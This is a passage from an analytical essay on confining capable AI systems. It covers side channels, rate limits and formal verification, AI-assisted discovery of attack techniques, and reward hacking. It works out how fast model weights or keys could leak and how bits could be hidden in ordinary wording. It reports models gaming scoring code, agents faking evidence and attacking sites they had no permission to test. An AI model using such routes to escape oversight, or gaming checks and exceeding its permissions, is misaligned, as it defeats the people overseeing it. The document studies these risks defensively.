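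Some of the conditions are looser than the engineer suggests. Seaborn and Dullien's program found useful memory cells by testing the machine it was on. In 2018 researchers in Amsterdam took control of a program on another computer without first running any code there. They used fast network cards that write directly into a server's memory, and sent enough traffic to hammer that memory. A limit on the traffic would have stopped them, so the attack still fits the engineer's general point that defenders should control how much an outsider can do.

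The conditions explain why Rowhammer has been of little use to criminals. They are less reassuring about confining an AI system, because developers routinely let such a system run programs on the target, which is the hardest condition for an outsider to meet.

### A machine with few openings

The engineer describes a machine that would eliminate nearly all of these conditions. Its code sits in read-only memory, and the processor can't run anything stored elsewhere. It has no browser, user accounts or spare applications. Separate network hardware drops unexpected traffic and limits the rate of the rest. Every message has a fixed format and a maximum size. The machine stands in a guarded building. Satellites and other safety-critical equipment already use many of these measures.

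Each message also carries an authentication tag, a number that only someone with the secret key can calculate. A typical tag has 128 bits, which allows about 3.4 × 10^38 values. If the network hardware lets through only 1,000 messages a second, an attacker without the key, however intelligent, would need about 10^28 years to try them all.

This guarantee depends on two assumptions. One is that the attacker doesn't know of a weakness in the cipher that nobody else has found, just as IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis before its rivals did. The other is that the machine leaks nothing about the correct tag when it rejects a bad one. The machine has to process every message before it can reject it, so side channels may help an attacker even without the key, though the engineer argues that they can't because the machine would accept nothing the attacker sends. If the machine compares the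 16 bytes of the tag one at a time and stops at the first wrong byte, it has the same weakness as the letter-by-letter password check, and an attacker may find a valid tag in at most 4,096 guesses (16 × 256). Constant-time comparison fixes this flaw, which Nate Lawson found in Google's Keyczar encryption library in 2009.

A rate limit can also rule out Rowhammer without predicting what the attacker might try. At 1,000 messages a second, 64 messages arrive between two recharges of a memory row. If a bit flips after 10,000 activations of a neighbouring row, each message would have to make the program activate that neighbouring row more than 150 times. In a program of a few hundred lines, an engineer can count the activations and show that no message causes that many.

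A system that watches network traffic for signs of an escaped AI is a harder case, because it has to read whatever the attacker sends. The engineer would spread the work over a cluster of computers and assume that an attacker may take over some of them. A separate central computer makes the decisions. It accepts only short alerts in a fixed format, sent by a simple device attached to each cluster computer. An attacker who controls a cluster computer can put false values in an alert but can't send any other kind of message. Each computer also sends a signal 100 times a second to show it is still working, and a person reviews every alert before anyone acts on it.

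An attacker could still suppress an alert or raise a false one. The engineer points out that the detector would make both kinds of mistake anyway, so what matters is whether an attacker can cause more of them. Even then, this would do much less harm than losing control of the central computer.

### How much a channel can carry

The mathematician Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that every noisy channel has a *capacity*, the highest rate at which any code can send information through it with as few errors as desired. How well a limit on capacity protects a secret depends on the secret's size.

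| Capacity | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits a second | A quarter of a second | About 250 years |
| 1 bit a second | About 4 minutes | About 250,000 years |
| 1 bit every 34 hours | 1 year | About 31 billion years |

A large AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can take up about a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Limiting a leak to one bit a second would therefore keep an AI system from copying itself out, but a 256-bit key could still leak in just over four minutes. If the key changed every minute, at most 60 of its bits could leak before it expired, and guessing the other 196 would be infeasible.

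Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel with steady random background noise is *C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), where *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Suppose a computer leaks a faint radio signal over a bandwidth of 100 hertz, and one metre away the signal is as strong as the noise. The capacity there is 100 × log₂(2), or 100 bits per second. In open space, the signal's power falls with the square of the distance. At ten metres, the signal is a hundredth as strong and the capacity is about 1.4 bits per second. At 100 metres, the capacity is about 0.014 bits per second.

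Distance therefore protects the terabyte far better than the key. Someone listening at 100 metres would need 18 million years to get the terabyte, but only about five hours to get the key. Walls and shielding would lengthen both times. The wartime engineers who read cipher machines from 80 feet away were also after a small amount of text.

Energy only weakly limits how fast data can leak. At room temperature, thermal noise means that a receiver needs at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules for each bit. A signal that delivered a millionth of a watt could in theory carry about 350 trillion bits a second, so in practice the protection comes from noise and shielding. Energy matters more when the attacker wants to change something at a distance. A program can make its computer's circuits radiate faintly, but the computer's power supply and parts can't flip a chosen bit in a shielded machine across the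 street.

Limits on incoming data are also less useful than they seem, because attacks can be short. The Slammer worm of 2003, which infected most of its roughly 75,000 victims within ten minutes, was 376 bytes long and would have taken 50 minutes to send at one bit a second. The fixed format of the engineer's machine protects it better against such an attack than its rate limit does.

### What the limits leave out

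An AI system that can send out only one bit a second can't write reports or software, so most useful systems need much faster output. If a system writes a 500-word page and can choose between two equally good wordings for every second word, it can hide 250 bits in the page, nearly a whole 256-bit key, and a careful reader will see nothing odd. Hiding a terabyte of model weights this way would take 32 billion pages, so the limit on hidden data still protects the weights. It doesn't stop the page's visible text from persuading the reader to do something unwise.

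Rich input causes similar trouble. Someone challenging the engineer pointed out that the traffic monitor would need frequent updates to recognise new AI systems. Each update can introduce mistakes, and an attacker could also compromise the people who write them. The engineer replied that complexity alone doesn't make a system vulnerable and that one should ask what the attacker controls. Both are right, but each update adds to what an attacker could control.

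Another objection is that an attack can cross layers of a system without looking like an attack on any of them. A program can leak data by varying the noise of a hard drive, which a microphone outside the computer can record. Someone guarding the software would see only a program using the drive, and someone guarding the hardware would see that the microphone isn't touching the computer. Mordechai Guri's team demonstrated such an attack in 2016, using the sounds of a drive's moving arm. They sent about three bits a second over distances of up to two metres, which is fast enough to leak a 256-bit key in under a minute and a half.

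The critic who makes this objection thinks it is nearly impossible for anyone short of a superintelligence to build a complicated system that could withstand a superintelligence. But an acoustic attack needs a program inside the computer and a receiver outside it. A confined AI is already inside, so defenders should concentrate on the receiver, for example by keeping phones out of the room. They don't need to know whether the drive, the fan or the screen will leak the data, but they do need to anticipate that sound could carry it.

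Computers that vote on each result protect against independent errors, but they may share a fault. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its backup guidance computer and then its main one within a tenth of a second, because both ran the same code and received a number too large for it. Using different code on each computer helps less than one might hope. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately for the same task, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. An attacker who finds such an input can make several computers fail together, without needing a lucky bit flip in each.

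An attacker can also exploit people. The engineer assumes that anyone with physical access to a machine can compromise it, so the design relies on guards, who can take bribes. It also relies on the people who make, deliver and install the parts. A chip that a supplier has tampered with may break the read-only memory rule without any message crossing the network.

The most general objection is that engineers can limit only the channels they know about. The Rowhammer count above assumed that what mattered was the number of activations. In 2023 a team including Mutlu published RowPress, which flips bits by keeping a row active longer each time. It typically needs ten to a hundred times fewer activations, and in extreme cases only one. An engineer who had counted activations correctly in 2022 would still have set the wrong limit. The margin of more than 150 activations per message would have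 shrunk to between 1 and 15. The small controller might well have survived, because RowPress needs unusual timing, but nobody would have known that it had lost most of its margin.

### Proofs that a superintelligence could not break

The most ambitious version of this reply replaces measured limits with mathematical proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from the premise that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They want dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesisers, military drones and the chips that run AI, to carry out an action only if it comes with a proof of safety. An AI could write the program and the proof, but humans would keep control of the proof checker. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and one existing checker is only about 300 lines long.

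The hardware would also have to resist tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, which would erase the secret keys as soon as they detected an attack. They acknowledge that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that an attacker might trigger the erasure deliberately to disable a device. They also expect AI systems to manipulate people by persuasion, bribery or blackmail, which is one reason they want hardware to enforce the rules. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes the aim as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

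Tegmark and Omohundro argue formally that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from a set of axioms if it is true in every structure that obeys those axioms. Computers have only finitely many states, so the two conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well find it.

This conclusion holds only when the axioms describe the machine completely. Suppose the axioms for a lock leave out heat. A lock that springs open when warm would satisfy them, so nobody can prove from them that the lock stays shut. But heat may not affect the real lock, in which case there is no proof and no attack. If the axioms instead include the assumption that heat has no effect, the proof goes through, but a blowtorch may still open the real lock. Even with complete axioms, a proof may exist but be far too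 long to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that an attack exists.

Critics focus on the gap between the axioms and the machine. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers verified that the landing software was free of certain internal errors, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfectly verified software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Checking would require continuous inspections, and an attacker might exploit the inspectors' access.

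Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a proof about a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He maintains a testing tool that about a million programmers use, and he supports formal verification as one method among several.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay by a supporter, argues that a model doesn't have to be exact. It may say only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees, and a proof based on it then holds for every temperature below 50. The essay also recommends a monitor that compares the running system with the model and switches to a cautious backup when they disagree. These are good answers to the complaint that the world is too complicated to describe precisely, but weaker answers to the problem of unmodelled channels. A model can allow for a range of temperatures only if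 someone thought to include temperature, and a monitor can detect disagreement only in the quantities it measures. For example, a cautious model of a 1995 encryption program could have allowed for every possible message and key and still left out running time.

*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025), an essay by an advocate of formal methods, says that an arbitrary superintelligence could probably still escape a formally verified box through side channels. The author still thinks confinement is more valuable than people used to believe, partly because they expect AI capabilities to develop differently than earlier writers imagined.

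Progress has been faster on software than on hardware. In a second talk titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that the success rate of automatic verification had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. When AI systems had to write both the program and its proof, they succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, from the British government research agency ARIA, describes plans for an open-source toolkit that would let many AI agents produce verified software. Neither source reports a proof that covers a chip's physical side channels. seL4's designers assumed that the hardware works correctly.

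A mechanical lock would be a small test of whether such proofs can apply to physical objects. *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposes designing a lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds then bet a supporter of the programme $10,000 against $1,000 that the project would fail. He wins at the end of 2026 if there is no verified design or there are fewer than three working copies. If the lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. Another commenter on the paper, who had worked on provable security in cryptography, doubted that researchers could define AI-driven attacks in time, since cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas.

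### Which systems the limits protect

The rejoinder is convincing for a machine with a small, fixed job, such as a valve controller, a railway signal or the central computer in the engineer's monitor. Such a machine runs nobody else's code, accepts short messages in one format, and can do little harm by answering them. A superhuman attacker would probably have to reach it through the people who build, guard or repair it. Yudkowsky's 1/3 probability of uncontainability seems too high for an attacker who can only send messages to such a machine.

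The rejoinder doesn't cover phones, browsers or cloud servers, which exist to run strangers' programs. It also gives little protection to a long-lived key on any machine where an attacker can run code, because a very slow leak is enough to reveal it.

A computer that confines a capable AI falls between these cases. A strict limit on outgoing data can stop the AI from copying its weights out, if the limit covers every route large enough to matter. Moving a terabyte within a year would take a leak of about 250,000 bits a second, which engineers are much more likely to notice than one of three bits a second. The same limit can't stop the AI from leaking a password or giving bad advice to the people who read its reports.

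## Is finding a new attack class limited by insight or by experiment?

Researchers discovered RowPress by testing real memory chips, whereas Paul Kocher discovered timing attacks by combining facts that programmers already knew. If most undiscovered attack classes resemble timing attacks, a machine that reasons better than people could find them by thinking, but if most resemble RowPress, it would have to run experiments, which take time, equipment and access to the target.

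### What cheap reasoning would change

If insight is the bottleneck, the facts behind the next attack class are already published, but nobody has put them together. Abundant machine reasoning should then produce new classes soon from documents alone, even for hardware the machine can't access.

If experiment is the bottleneck instead, plausible ideas are plentiful and the slow part is learning which are true. Abundant reasoning would produce many more candidates, but confirmed discoveries would cluster where tests are fast and automatic, as they are for web servers. Discoveries of classes like Rowhammer, which are slower to test, would continue at roughly the old pace.

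Most research mixes insight and experiment, so faster reasoning speeds up only part of it. If a team spends a share *r* of its time on reasoning and the rest on experiments, and a machine does the reasoning *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *r*) + *r*/*s*). Even if reasoning took no time, the project would speed up by a factor of only 1/(1 − *r*), which is 5 if reasoning used to take 80% of the time and 1.25 if it took 20%.

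The formula assumes that each discovery takes a fixed number of experiments. A better reasoner might need fewer. But a correct idea doesn't always make the experiment easy. Anders Fogh had the right idea about Meltdown in 2017 and still got no data out of the processor.

### Random programs against real processors

Since Spectre, several groups have automated the search for processor flaws by *fuzzing*, which means running huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for something to go wrong. A processor that leaks secrets still gives correct answers, so the fuzzer has to look for some other sign of a leak.

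*Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) tests a processor against a *contract*, a precise statement of everything an attacker is allowed to learn by watching the processor's cache. A strict contract might let the attacker learn which addresses a program reads, but nothing about work the processor discards. The tool generates a short random program and runs it on two inputs that should look the same under the contract. If the cache ends up in different states, the processor has leaked more than the contract allows. The test doesn't require knowledge of how the processor works inside.

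On an ordinary desktop PC, the tool found the simplest version of Spectre in under five minutes on average. It took 73 minutes to find another version, in which the processor wrongly guesses that a read doesn't depend on an earlier write. Two related flaws that specialists had published in 2019 and 2020 took under eight minutes each. Oleksenko and colleagues explain that a leak shows up in many programs, and the search needs to find only one.

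Human researchers took more than 20 years to find Spectre, but the comparison overstates the machine's achievement because the team already knew these flaws existed. They chose groups of instructions that each exposed a different kind of leak, and for the 2019 and 2020 flaws they switched on the processor behaviour that causes them.

The tool also found two variants of Spectre that nobody had described. Division takes longer for some numbers than for others. The next instruction leaves a trace in the cache only if the division finishes before the processor detects that it guessed wrongly. The cache therefore reveals how long the division took, and so something about the numbers. Existing defences stop both variants, so the team didn't report them to Intel.

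In another case, reasoning and experiment worked together. Designers of some defences had assumed that a discarded write never changes the cache. The tool found no exception on one generation of Intel chips but found one on a later generation. CheckMate, another research tool, had already predicted from a model of how processors work that discarded writes could change the cache, and the experiment showed which chips this applied to.

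The search watches one cache, so it would miss a leak that appears only elsewhere in the processor. A flaw that needs a complicated combination of events may be too rare for random programs to hit. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) claims that its faster version of the method can discover "entirely new classes of speculation". By the broken-assumption test, though, a new kind of wrong guess is a technique within the speculative-execution class.

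*Osiris* (2021) covers the opposite case, in which the channel is unknown. The tool picks three random instruction sequences. The first puts the processor into a starting condition, the second may disturb that condition, and the tool times the third. If the third sequence's duration depends on whether the second ran, the three form a side channel.

| Search | What people supplied | What the search found | Grade |
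|---|---|---|---|
| Transynther (2020) | Known Meltdown-type attacks to vary | New variants, one of which the team used to recover RSA keys | Technique |
| Revizor (2021) | A contract for what may leak | Four known attacks and two minor variants | Technique |
| Osiris (2021) | The three-step pattern of a timing channel | Four timing channels nobody had described | Technique |
| Ormandy's fuzzer (2023) | A way to tell when a processor miscalculates | Zenbleed, a flaw in one family of AMD chips | Instance |

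Zenbleed is the most damaging find in the table. A processor can mark half of a register as zero and release the storage behind it for other uses. If it does this while running ahead on a wrong guess, it has to undo the step. Some AMD chips did so by removing the mark, even though the storage might by then hold another program's data, which could then be read through the register. An attacker could read about 30 kilobytes a second from each core, including passwords and keys from other virtual machines.

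Chipmakers already fuzz their own products extensively, but Tavis Ormandy gives two reasons in *Zenbleed* why his search found a bug they had missed. He guided the search with the processor's *performance counters*, which record internal events, so the fuzzer could tell when a random program had triggered something unusual. He also ran each program a second time with added instructions that forced the processor to finish its work step by step. Both runs should give the same result, so a difference indicated a bug. AMD's testers had the chips and plenty of computing time, so Ormandy's contribution was a better idea about how to search.

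None of these searches produced a new attack class, but they show that machines easily find new variants once somebody has written down what counts as a failure. This fits well with Schneier's condition that people must first formalise a system's rules and supply feedback.

Researchers have only recently begun using language models in this search. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (May 2026) stated that nobody had systematically studied using them to find side channels. *ProcReverser* (November 2026) presents a group of AI agents that investigate how a processor works without access to its design.

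### Confusing two servers about where a request ends

*Can AI do novel security research?* (Kettle, 2026) describes the fullest test of whether AI can invent attack techniques. Kettle built a system called the HTTP Terminator to invent new forms of request smuggling and try them on live websites.

These attacks make a website's outer and inner servers place the end of a request at different points. This endangers other visitors because the outer server often sends everyone's requests over a single connection, so the inner server may treat the last part of an attacker's request as the start of the next visitor's.

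In the version that interested Kettle most, the inner server reads one request from the outer server as two. It sends back an extra response, and from then on the outer server matches responses to the wrong visitors. The attacker may receive a page meant for someone else, including that person's login credentials.

Kettle had spent four years on this kind of attack and thought he was better qualified to judge new forms of it than to judge anything else. He counted an idea as proven only if it worked on someone else's real website. Anyone can point an AI at a server's code and get original tricks that don't work in any realistic setup.

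### The rediscovery test

Before building the system, Kettle wanted to know whether models could have a good idea. He had once invented a technique and never published it, so no model could have read about it. The technique detects whether an outer server alters text on its way to the inner one. For example, if the inner server rejects any line longer than 64,040 characters, a tester might replace two ordinary characters with two unusual ones and find that the longest accepted line is now ten characters shorter. The outer server must have expanded the unusual pair by ten characters.

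He asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models then available how to detect such changes, and none proposed the ruler. When he then asked about one specific kind of text and ruled out an obvious but often useless answer, the success rate rose to 5%.

He then gave the models the inspiration he had used himself, an older trick of his that relied on the maximum length of part of a domain name. Their success rate fell back to 0%. The old trick measured response times, and the models focused on the timing and missed the general idea of using a limit to measure something. Shortly before he published, he repeated the test with newer models, and the same hint raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 30%.

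A 5% success rate is useful if testing is quick. Forty-five independent attempts at that rate have a 90% chance of including the right idea (1 − 0.95^45). A researcher who can check 45 ideas automatically overnight loses little by using a model that is nearly always wrong. Someone who has to spend a week in the laboratory on each idea would need most of a year.

The test covers only one technique, though, and Kettle knew the answer when he refined the question. An attacker who didn't know it might never have asked about that kind of text or ruled out that wrong answer. The rise from 0% to 30% is still good evidence that newer models make better use of an analogy.

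### Thirty thousand ideas from the standards

When Kettle asked a model for new attacks, much of the output looked copied from his own publications. He concluded that long prompts full of existing work were steering the models towards old ideas. So he cut 138 web and email standards documents into 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. A model read each fragment separately and proposed one to five requests that a server might mishandle. His instructions avoided the usual names for the attack so that the model wouldn't default to the usual examples. After removing duplicates, he had 30,000 candidate requests.

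He tested them on 30,000 websites whose owners had invited outsiders to look for flaws. The test sends an ordinary request and records the answer. It then sends a candidate over a separate connection and checks whether the ordinary request now gets a different answer. One visitor's request should never affect another's, so any change is suspicious, and the tester doesn't need to predict what the change will look like.

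Kettle kept the traffic below one request a second to each site. At that rate, sending each of 30,000 candidates once to a site takes at least 8.3 hours, though he can test all the sites in parallel. The system can also combine candidates, which he says would eventually give more than a billion variations for each site. Sending those to one site would take over 31 years at one a second. The models can therefore supply far more ideas than even this very fast experiment can check.

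About 700 targets were vulnerable. The most successful candidate came from a remark in an old standard about a label that belongs only on certain responses. Kettle writes that he would never have paid the remark much attention. The elaborate attack that the model built from it failed on every site, but a simpler version worked on more than 200, including an American bank's, and on several makes of server. The remark was found by reasoning, but it took experiment to find a use of it that worked.

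A fault in the testing code provides even clearer evidence that experiment can be the limit. For months the code had been damaging every request of one kind before sending it. When Kettle fixed the fault, many attacks that the system had invented months earlier turned out to work. One of them affected most of a bank's public servers, and the system accidentally collected one of the bank's access keys while developing a demonstration.

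The agents that turned findings into demonstrated attacks were much less impressive. They mistook normal server behaviour for vulnerabilities, and some passed the checks with false evidence. When Kettle led them to believe they were in a simulation, some became reckless and tried to attack websites he had no permission to test. He got reliable results only after he used fixed code instead of the agents for the final verdict.

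### Shared-Parser Confusion

The system's most interesting proposal was a by-product of explaining its successes. Kettle had a model examine the evidence for each successful attack, suggest explanations, and assess whether they had consequences beyond that attack. While analysing an attack that used the response-only label, the model noted that the label's rule was written for responses. A *parser* is the code that reads a message and works out its structure. If a server uses the same parser for requests and responses, it will apply response rules to requests too.

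In some runs the model went further and suggested that attackers could reach any of a server's response-handling features through a request. Kettle immediately recognised the idea's potential. It also explained odd behaviour he had seen before, such as servers obeying a cookie instruction in a request when only responses should contain one. He named the idea *Shared-Parser Confusion*. He writes that the system proposed it, he validated it, and neither would have discovered it alone.

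Kettle then searched for earlier work. The closest he found was a set of attacks on the Apache web server, published in 2024 by the Taiwanese researcher Orange Tsai. One of them made Apache act on a response instruction in a way its designers hadn't intended. Kettle considers the overlap partial because Tsai concentrated on Apache and didn't generalise the idea to other servers.

For now, Shared-Parser Confusion is best described as a new technique with a fair chance of becoming a class, if someone uses it for attacks that don't depend on request boundaries. It breaks the assumption that a server applies the rules for responses only to responses, though Tsai had arguably already broken part of that assumption in one product. It differs from the older family that Ali and Smith survey in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, in which two parsers interpret the same input differently.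 In Shared-Parser Confusion, one parser handles two kinds of message that it should treat differently. But the attacks that Kettle demonstrated with it did their damage by making servers misread where a request ends, which attackers have been doing since 2005.

The model's step from Tsai's case to the general idea resembles Shacham's generalisation from years of attacks that reused existing code. That is evidence for machine insight, but the model made the connection only some of the time, and somebody had to notice when it did.

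The system also produced leads that nobody has turned into working attacks. On one site, a server answered a single request twice, without any disagreement about where the request ended. Kettle calls this *response forking* and considers it effectively a new class of the attack, but he couldn't exploit it there.

### How far Kettle's conclusions hold

Kettle concludes that what an autonomous system can discover depends on its automatic test. If the test is too loose, the real finds are lost among false alarms, and if it is too specific, it finds only what its designer expected. He advises researchers who want to avoid competing with AI to choose topics that are hard to test automatically. His own results strongly support his conclusion, as do the processor searches, where Ormandy succeeded by building a better test.

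He also concludes that the models made small connections but missed broader ones that he could see. Telling a model that it wasn't thinking big enough helped only a little. These findings describe particular models in 2026, and his rediscovery test suggests they could go out of date quickly.

He also found that a human helped most by following up surprises. For example, a bug once mangled a candidate request, and the mangled version made an investment website leak part of its memory. That prompted him to add a detector for odd-looking responses. After he extended it, the detector caught a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, software that passes web traffic between servers. Each time, he saw something strange and decided to change the code. But he thinks he could have let the system change its own detectors, and it might then have followed up some of the surprises without him.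 So part of what the human added reflects how he built the system rather than what the models could do.

The evidence on novelty is weaker because Kettle is the judge of it, and much of the earlier work in the field is his own. His employer, PortSwigger, also has a commercial interest. A post on its site, *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes 2026), links the research to Burp AT, its AI testing product. Kettle's summary for the company, *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (PortSwigger 2026), calls Shared-Parser Confusion "a genuinely new class of vulnerability", but his full paper more often calls it a concept. He has released the system's code. The maker of Apache Traffic Server has patched the flaw, which confirms that the vulnerability was real but not that the method was new.

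Outside reactions were favourable but didn't settle the question either. PentesterLab's *AI as a research partner, not a replacement* (2026), a newsletter from a security training company, praised the method more than the web attacks. It also reported that researchers at the firm elttam, who found six ways to run code on an AI workflow product, got much more from models after a human had picked a promising direction. *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), from the podcast Risky Business, accepted that AI can do novel security research, though not from a single prompt. Risky Business had also run a sponsored interview, *James Kettle built an AI hacker* (2026), in May. Neither reaction includes an independent check of what had already been published.

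In a similar case a little earlier, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to find a way for one home computer to fill 32 gigabytes of a web server's memory in about 20 seconds, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack*. The attack is a technique that combines two methods attackers already used, one that makes a server expand tiny messages and one that keeps connections open. Web servers are again easy to test.

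Kettle's paper doesn't include the comparison that would best separate insight from experiment, which is to send 30,000 randomly altered requests through the same tests and count how many work. If random changes had done nearly as well, the models' reading of the standards would have contributed little. It seems to have contributed something, because 200 sites were vulnerable to an attack based on an obscure sentence about responses, and random changes would rarely put the label that attack needs in the right place.

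If experiments are the main limit, an attacker's ability to experiment in private matters a great deal. Anyone can buy a common processor and search it for years without alerting a defender. An attacker with only a remote connection to a rare, purpose-built machine gets few attempts, and the operators can watch each one. A confined AI that can run programs is in a much better position than that remote attacker, because it can experiment on the machine that holds it. Revizor tested more than 200 random programs an hour on a desktop PC, with several hundred inputs each.

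## Do trained agents exploit flaws their designers did not foresee?

Revizor and the HTTP Terminator found flaws because researchers built them to do so. Other automatic searches have found flaws by accident, when their designers wanted a circuit that oscillates at a chosen frequency, for example, or a program that plays a video game well. These accidental finds seem to support the argument about superhuman attackers, because the searches were far less intelligent than the engineers they surprised and were not designed to break anything.

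### Why a search finds routes nobody planned

An automatic search produces candidates and scores them. An evolutionary algorithm makes many slightly altered copies of a design, scores each one, and builds the next round from the best. Reinforcement learning adjusts a program so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. In both methods, the designer's purpose affects the search only through the score, so the search keeps a candidate that scores well even if it does so in a way the designer would have forbidden. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

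Designers usually check that the score makes sense for the candidates they can imagine, but the search also tries others. Suppose one in a million variants of a game-playing program triggers a bug worth a huge number of points. A search that tries 800,000 variants has a 55% chance of hitting the bug at least once (1 − e^(−0.8)). If it finds the bug, the search copies that variant and refines it.

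### Circuits that used the room around them

In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He used a chip that software can rewire, and evolved the wiring of a ten-by-ten-cell corner of it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes how he scored each candidate by loading it onto the real chip and measuring what it did. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the search succeeded after thousands of generations, and the circuit needed no clock or external components.

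Some cells in Thompson's evolved circuit had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. Engineers treat each cell on this kind of chip as a switch that is either on or off. The circuit relied on electrical effects that this description leaves out, possibly stray capacitance between its parts.

*The Evolved Radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a stranger result. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady signal. Designers normally set the frequency with a capacitor, but he gave the evolutionary search only ten transistors and a board of switches to connect them. Circuits scored higher for a stronger output and for keeping more steadily to 25 kHz over 20 measurements, taken within two milliseconds.

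Ten of the 20 runs produced a working oscillator. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating properly. They used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady long enough to pass the test. The score depended on the unstated assumption that any steady signal coming out of the circuit started there.

Several of the working oscillators also depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones could change the frequency by 30%.

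Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could have produced the radio, because a programmer has to specify in advance which parts of the surroundings can affect the circuit. The same limit would apply to an attacker looking for side channels without access to the real chip.

### Bugs in games and simulated worlds

A search inside a simulation can exploit mistakes in the simulation or in the code that calculates the score. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers for stories of evolutionary algorithms that had surprised them, received 90, and published 32. In one, a system for repairing faulty programs compared each candidate's output with files of correct answers. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks.

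In another story, Charles Ofria wanted to remove mutations that made small self-copying programs copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment. The programs evolved to detect the test, stop copying during it, and copy quickly afterwards.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, evolved programs to play Atari games. Each run used 400 processors for ten hours and tried 798 variants per round. One of the three runs on Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, produced a program that triggered a previously unknown bug. After the first level, the program jumped about in a way that made the cubes blink and the score climb towards a million.

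That program averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, while the best programs from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Its scores had a standard deviation of 433,050, about what you would expect if the bug appeared in a quarter of the games and gave nearly a million points each time.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of walls, boxes and ramps. They rewarded the teams only for hiding and seeking, not for using the objects. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to climb over the walls, and after another 10 million the hiders were locking the ramps out of reach.

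After about 380 million games, when the researchers thought the agents had no new strategies left to find, the seekers began to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let an agent push itself along while holding the box it was standing on. People would need more than 700 years to play that many games at one a minute without a break.

### Models that cheat in tests

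The early searches had no representation of what their designers wanted, but a modern language model can usually describe it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that this doesn't stop models from cheating. In one task from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program. Its submission returned the answer the scoring program had already computed, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 said no every time.

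METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks. On a second set, where the model could read the scoring code, it cheated in about 30% of runs, more than 43 times as often. The second set may also have been harder, so access to the code is only one possible explanation for the difference.

Instructions not to cheat helped little. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 runs, and in 80% again when METR told it not to cheat. When METR told it not to "reward hack", it planned to cheat in 70%, but with so few runs the difference could easily be chance. METR's human testers had a financial reason to cheat, yet METR knew of only one who had done so in a similar way.

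The problem had grown by 2026. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16% of successful runs on METR's hardest tasks involved cheating. Cheating also began to interfere with measurement. METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way.

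| How METR treats a cheating run | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As no result | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The estimates differ by a factor of about 24 because the model cheated on some of the longest tasks, which affect the result most. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It counts both exploiting bugs in the test and using methods the task forbids as cheating, so the table doesn't measure hacking ability.

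*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that stronger models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies disagree about whether they cheat more often. Two studies found that more capable models generally cheat more, though each found an exception in one company's models. A third study found the opposite.

### The attack on Hugging Face

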